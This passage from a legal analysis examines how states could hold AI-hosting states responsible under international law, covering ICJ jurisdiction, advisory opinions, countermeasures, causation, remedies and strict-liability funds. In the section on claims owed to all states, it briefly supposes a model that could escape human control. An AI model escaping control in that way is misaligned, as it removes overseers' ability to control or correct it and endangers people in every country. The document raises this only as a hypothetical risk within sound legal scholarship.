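In 2001 the International Law Commission finished a second set of articles, the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which cover what follows when a state breaks any international obligation. Under article 14(3), a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs. An earlier rapporteur, Roberto Ago, had proposed in 1978 that a state commits no breach "unless" the event follows a lack of prevention, according to the United Nations' *State responsibility*. The drafters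 deleted Ago's article but kept a rule on when the breach occurs, according to a 1999 United Nations text. The International Court of Justice applied that rule in its 2007 genocide judgment, holding that a state violates the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place.

If a state breaches the no-harm rule only when harm occurs, countries at risk from AI could have no claim until it is too late. Suppose Britain lets a company release an untested model in January, and in June someone uses it to shut down hospitals in Manila. The Philippines would have no claim in January, when testing could still have saved patients.

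The duties to assess a danger and notify other states avoid this difficulty, because a state can break them before any harm occurs, as Costa Rica did with its road. Brunnée, in *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, notes that the Court found no breach of the no-harm rule itself, because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. This departed from the common assumption among environmental lawyers that a state which skipped a required step also broke the duty of prevention. Still, Brunnée thinks procedural breaches are easier to prove, and that proving them can push a state to correct its conduct.

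Two judges in that case gave different reasons why a state can be responsible before harm occurs. Donoghue (2015), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Donoghue*, reasoned from a single duty of due diligence that covers every phase of a project, so careless planning can be a breach even if it does no damage. She doubted that state practice supported a separate rule on assessments. Dugard (2015), in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*, thought there was such a rule and that it had to be separate, because otherwise a state could wait to see whether harm occurred and then argue that it had never needed to investigate.

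Dugard's rule would be simpler to enforce against an AI host, because a court would only have to check whether the state had the model assessed. Donoghue's would cover more kinds of carelessness, including notifying a neighbour too late. Only Nicaragua could take samples from the San Juan River, so Donoghue found it hard to see how Costa Rica could assess the effects without asking Nicaragua first. Similarly, the Philippines knows best which software its hospitals run. But the opinion offers limited support for a claim about a private AI developer, because Donoghue expressly set aside private activities not attributable to the state and "ultra-hazardous" activities.

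In its 2025 climate opinion, the Court came closer to Donoghue's view. It listed failing to regulate emissions and failing to assess their effects as examples of wrongful acts, but did not explain how this fits with article 14(3). The opinion and the article are compatible if the duty of prevention is a duty to regulate carefully, which a state can breach as soon as it fails to regulate.

All of this concerns the environment. If a host state owes only the older *Corfu Channel* duty for AI, other countries probably could not hold it responsible until it knew of a particular danger and did nothing.

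### Suing at the International Court of Justice

The Court can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) describes four ways to consent. Two states can agree to submit a particular dispute, or the defendant can consent after the other state has filed its case, as France has done twice. A treaty can give the Court jurisdiction, but neither of the two human rights Covenants does. Finally, a state can declare in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction over disputes with other states that have done the same.

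In February 2026, Iceland became the 75th state with a declaration accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (Karsu, 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction*). The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* marks the declarations of the United States and France as ended and has no entry for China. France withdrew its declaration in 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. The United States withdrew its own in 1985, during Nicaragua's case over American support for rebels. Neither is likely to accept compulsory jurisdiction again for a case about AI.

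The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but Penny thinks the declaration probably has no real compulsory effect. A claimant must give Britain six months' written notice, and Britain may amend or withdraw its declaration with immediate effect. If the Philippines gave notice in January, Britain could withdraw before July and prevent the case. Canada adopted both terms in 2023. Poland also requires six months' notice, but its withdrawal takes effect only after six months, so a claimant that acts quickly might still file in time.

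Britain also excludes disputes with present and former members of the Commonwealth, which rules out Kenya, and Kenya has ended its own declaration. The Philippines' declaration excludes any dispute that the country "considers to be essentially within its domestic jurisdiction". The other side can rely on a claimant's reservations, so Britain could reply that it considers the regulation of British AI companies a domestic matter.

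Smaller hosts are sometimes more exposed to lawsuits than the main ones. Ireland has a declaration, so the Philippines could try to sue it for failing to disconnect AI agents on Irish servers, although Ireland could rely on the same Philippine reservation. Germany, Japan and India have declarations too.

If the Court did have jurisdiction, it could act before anyone was hurt. It can order interim measures to prevent irreparable damage while a case continues, and it held in 2001 that such orders are binding. It might order a state to suspend a model's release until the developer had tested it. Enforcement would still be difficult. A state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but all four main host states have a veto there. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment Nicaragua had won.

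### Asking the Court for an opinion

An advisory opinion does not require the host state's consent. The UN General Assembly can request one by majority vote. In 1994 it requested one on nuclear weapons by 78 votes to 43, even though the United States, Britain and France voted against. Foster recounts that the request for an opinion on climate change began with a campaign by law students, which Vanuatu and other small island states took up.

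The climate request had two parts, one on states' obligations and the other on the consequences for states that "have caused significant harm". A request about AI could follow the same pattern:

1. What must states do under international law to prevent AI developers within their jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm in other states?
2. What are the legal consequences for a state that fails to do so, whether or not harm has occurred?

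The last words matter because a question limited to states that had already caused harm might leave out failures to test or regulate. The sponsors could also ask directly whether the duty of prevention extends beyond the environment, and when a person abroad comes within a host state's jurisdiction. The Court left the question about jurisdiction unanswered in 2025.

*In a general manner* (Papadaki, 2026) argues that the Court's broad reading of the climate request led it away from addressing the responsibility of particular groups of states. Judge Yusuf objected that the General Assembly had wanted to know what the states doing the damage owed to the most vulnerable countries, and that the Court had in effect rewritten the question.

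A precise question is risky because the Court might answer no. Governments had made climate treaties for three decades before they asked for an opinion, whereas the legal texts on AI are recent and mostly voluntary. If the Court found that customary international law does not yet require states to prevent harm from AI, host governments would cite the opinion for years. A narrower request about cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the evidence of danger is better, would probably be safer than one about AI in general.

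### Complaints, protests and countermeasures

The Human Rights Committee can hear an individual's complaint against a state only if that state has joined the First Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Of the main host states, only France has joined it. Someone in Manila could bring a complaint against France over a French developer's model, after trying the French courts, but could not bring one against the United States, Britain or China over a model developed there.

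States can also complain about one another under article 41 of the Covenant if both have accepted the procedure. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Philippines have all accepted it. The Philippines could complain to the Committee about the United States over a dangerous model, although the United States would deny that the Covenant protects people abroad. The procedure leads to conciliation, not a ruling, and no state used it for more than forty years after it came into force in 1979.

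| Host state | Can another state sue it at the International Court without fresh consent? | Can individuals complain under the Covenant? | Can other states complain under article 41? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | In theory, but it can withdraw during the notice period | No | Yes |
| France | No | Yes | No |

A state can make a diplomatic protest without anyone's permission, and the protest can change the host state's legal position. Knowledge is a condition of the *Corfu Channel* duty. If the Philippines sent Washington evidence that a particular model could disable Philippine hospitals, the United States could no longer claim that it did not know. A detailed protest before an attack might therefore be more useful than one made afterwards.

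An injured state may also take countermeasures, which means suspending an obligation it owes to the state in breach. For example, it might stop applying part of an aviation treaty until the host state regulated the developer. It must first call on the host state to comply and offer to negotiate, the measure must be proportionate, and it may not use force. If it takes countermeasures and the host state has not broken the law, it commits a breach of its own. This is a serious risk here because lawyers still dispute whether the duty covers AI.

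A small country also has little it could suspend that would hurt the United States or China more than itself. It can still take unfriendly steps that need no legal claim, such as blocking the developer's service or refusing it public contracts. These may work better on a company that wants customers abroad, but they would not stop a terrorist from using the model elsewhere.

### Can foreign victims use national courts?

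State immunity will usually prevent victims from suing the host government in their own country's courts. They could sue in the host state's courts instead, but the law there may not let them rely on the international duty.

In the United States, the Senate ratified the Covenant on the understanding that people could not directly enforce its main provisions in court. The statute that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes injuries suffered abroad and many policy decisions. A 1789 law lets foreigners sue over some violations of international law, but the Supreme Court has limited it to a few well-established rules and to claims with a strong connection to American territory. A developer in California would provide that connection, but a duty to regulate AI is far from well established.

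Suing the developer is more realistic, though it does not directly address the host state's conduct. American judges may send such cases elsewhere. After the Bhopal gas leak, a judge in New York ruled in 1986 that the victims' claims against Union Carbide belonged in India. English courts have recently been more open, and in 2019 the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue the mining company Vedanta in England over pollution in Zambia. France's 2017 law on corporate vigilance also lets people ask a court to make a large company comply with the law. In China, a foreigner would have little chance of getting a court to order the government to control a company it supports.

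Even a simple claim about AI can raise these problems. Tran recalls an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He did not sue, but if he had, a court would have had to decide which country's courts could hear the case and which country's law applied. If a firm in Southeast Asia built a medical chatbot on an American company's open model and the chatbot gave dangerous advice, the local firm's liability would be fairly clear, but the law on the American company's share is unsettled.

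### Could an uninjured state bring the claim?

A country whose hospitals have been attacked may be too poor to sue or too dependent on the host state to complain. Other states could take up the case if the duty is an erga omnes obligation, one that a state owes to the international community as a whole.

The Court held in its climate opinion that the duties to protect the climate system are obligations of this kind, because all states have a common interest in shared parts of the environment such as the atmosphere and the high seas. According to Foster, scholars see this as the first time the Court has acknowledged that any state may invoke responsibility for a breach of such an obligation.

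This reasoning does not transfer easily to AI. An attack on a hospital's computers in Manila injures mainly the Philippines, because those computers are not a shared resource like the atmosphere. The Court did include the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, but only as part of protecting the environment from greenhouse gases. A model that could start a pandemic or escape human control fits the reasoning better, since it threatens every country. But many of those countries might not need to rely on a common interest, because they would be at risk themselves.

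Human rights law offers another basis for a claim. The International Court of Justice has accepted that all parties to some treaties have a legal interest in compliance, which is how The Gambia could sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over the treatment of the Rohingya. States could make the same argument about the right to life, but they would still have to show that the host state's duty to protect that right extends to people abroad.

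An uninjured state could ask the host state to stop the breach, promise not to repeat it and compensate the victims, but could not claim money for itself. As Papadaki notes, it would also need a basis for jurisdiction, so this kind of standing would not overcome the United States' 1985 withdrawal from the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

The law may become clearer, because on 30 July 2026 the International Law Commission added the identification and legal consequences of these obligations to its programme and appointed Masahiko Asada as special rapporteur. Governments could ask Asada to consider whether the obligations cover dangers that threaten all states but do not involve a shared natural resource.

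### What would the claimant have to prove, and what could it win?

To obtain compensation, the injured state must link its losses to the host state's failure. In the climate case, the Court said that a claimant must prove causation in each case, but that how close the link must be can vary with the rule broken and the injury. It rejected some states' argument that causation is impossible to prove when the causes are so diffuse, and others' argument that a court should presume it.

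A state can bring a claim even if several parties contributed to the harm. Suppose an American company failed to test its agents, Ireland left them running on servers in its territory after a warning, and a customer in Nigeria directed them at hospitals in Manila. The Philippines could hold Ireland responsible for its own part without suing the United States. However, the Court will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a state that is not a party. The claim should therefore concern Ireland's failure to disconnect the servers, which the Court could judge without deciding whether the United States had regulated the company properly.

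Secrecy may be a greater obstacle, because the developer and the host government hold most of the evidence. The Court can ask a state for documents but cannot seize them. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the Court declined to draw adverse conclusions from the refusal. The United States could similarly withhold its tests of an unreleased model. The Philippines would do better to preserve its hospitals' records and base part of its claim on the absence of any notice or published assessment, which it can show without secret files.

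If the claimant wins, the first remedy is cessation. For climate change, the Court said that a state may have to revoke wrongful laws and other measures, and use every means at its disposal to reduce emissions. A state hosting AI companies might have to pass a law, give a regulator the power to block releases, or order a company to take a model offline. The Court can also require guarantees of non-repetition where appropriate, such as a commitment to have future models tested by outsiders. None of these remedies would recover open weights that people had already downloaded.

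Compensation covers losses that can be valued in money. When the evidence of a loss is incomplete, the Court may, in exceptional cases, award a single overall sum. It did so in 2022 for Uganda's conduct in the Congo. The Congo had claimed more than $11 billion and received $325 million. A country that lost thousands of people to an AI-assisted attack might likewise prove the breach but recover only a small part of its loss.

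Even a willing state could not pay full compensation for the worst disasters. At $10 million a life, the figure used earlier to compare precautions, ten million deaths would come to $100 trillion, about three times what the American economy produces in a year. If everyone died, no one would be left to bring a claim, hear it or pay it. A government that knows it will never pay the full cost has less reason to prevent the disaster, so for these dangers the remedies that matter are those available before the harm.

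### Strict liability and shared funds

Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim's state must show that the object caused the damage, but does not have to show that the launching state took too little care. The Convention also covers private launches, and a state can be liable because a company launched from its territory. All four main host states have joined the Convention.

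In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, Cosmos 954, broke up and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay three million. The two governments settled the claim through diplomacy, which is the normal procedure under the Space Liability Convention. If diplomacy fails, either side can demand a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound.

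Under a similar treaty for AI, the Philippines would not have to prove that the United States had regulated a developer badly, but it would still have to prove that the developer's model caused the harm. Investigators can usually trace a piece of a satellite to its launch, whereas the harm from an AI model may pass through customers, criminals and other companies' software. States accepted strict liability for space when launches were rare and governments carried out most of them. They would be more reluctant to accept it for a product with hundreds of millions of users, unless the treaty covered only major disasters.

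Tran draws on nuclear power, vaccination, finance and environmental law to identify several features that a system for cross-border AI harm might borrow. These include strict liability and channelling, which directs claims to one party that the law chooses in advance, as nuclear treaties do with the operator of a power plant. Patients harmed by the medical chatbot would then know whether to claim against the local firm or the American developer. Pooled funds could pay victims without anyone first deciding who was at fault. The International Law Commission's 2006 principles already recommend a similar combination for physical accidents.

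Private insurers can cover losses that are easy to measure, but Tran notes that governments often have to step in for catastrophes such as nuclear accidents. Taxpayers might reasonably object to doing the same for AI. Vaccination protects the public, which helps justify public compensation for the few people it injures, but it is less obvious why the public should insure a private company's model. Tran proposes no particular institution, because rivalry between the leading AI countries makes agreement on binding liability unlikely for now.

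### What the duties can do without a court

Even when nobody can sue a host state, the duties can still influence governments and judges. The climate opinion is the best recent test of this because it is not binding. According to Papadaki, members of the International Law Commission had drawn on it within a year in every topic on their current programme. The rapporteur on compensation, Mārtiņš Paparinskis, used it to discuss harm for which several states are responsible, a problem that a claim about AI would also raise.

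These citations come from lawyers, but courts that can bind governments have also referred to the opinion. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights did so in a case about Norwegian oil, and held that before a state approves extraction, it must assess the emissions from burning the fuel, including when it is burned abroad. Norway won the case, but the ruling still requires officials to examine effects outside their own country, which is close to what a duty to assess AI models would require.

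The opinion has done much less to persuade governments that reject it, such as the United States. Judge Nolte warned that the Court was not clear enough about the difficulties of climate litigation and might raise "false hopes". An opinion on AI could also disappoint people who expect it to stop a particular company.

These duties would be more useful to officials who already wanted to regulate and needed an argument. A minister could cite an obligation to other countries to justify the cost of protecting models from theft. Diplomats negotiating Britain's proposed Manchester Compact could use the same argument for incident warnings.

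The duties could also affect how judges read national laws. Since 1804, American courts have tried to interpret unclear acts of Congress in ways that do not violate international law. If Congress passed a law on catastrophic AI risk without specifying where the victims must be, lawyers could use the duty of prevention to argue that the law covers deaths in Manila.
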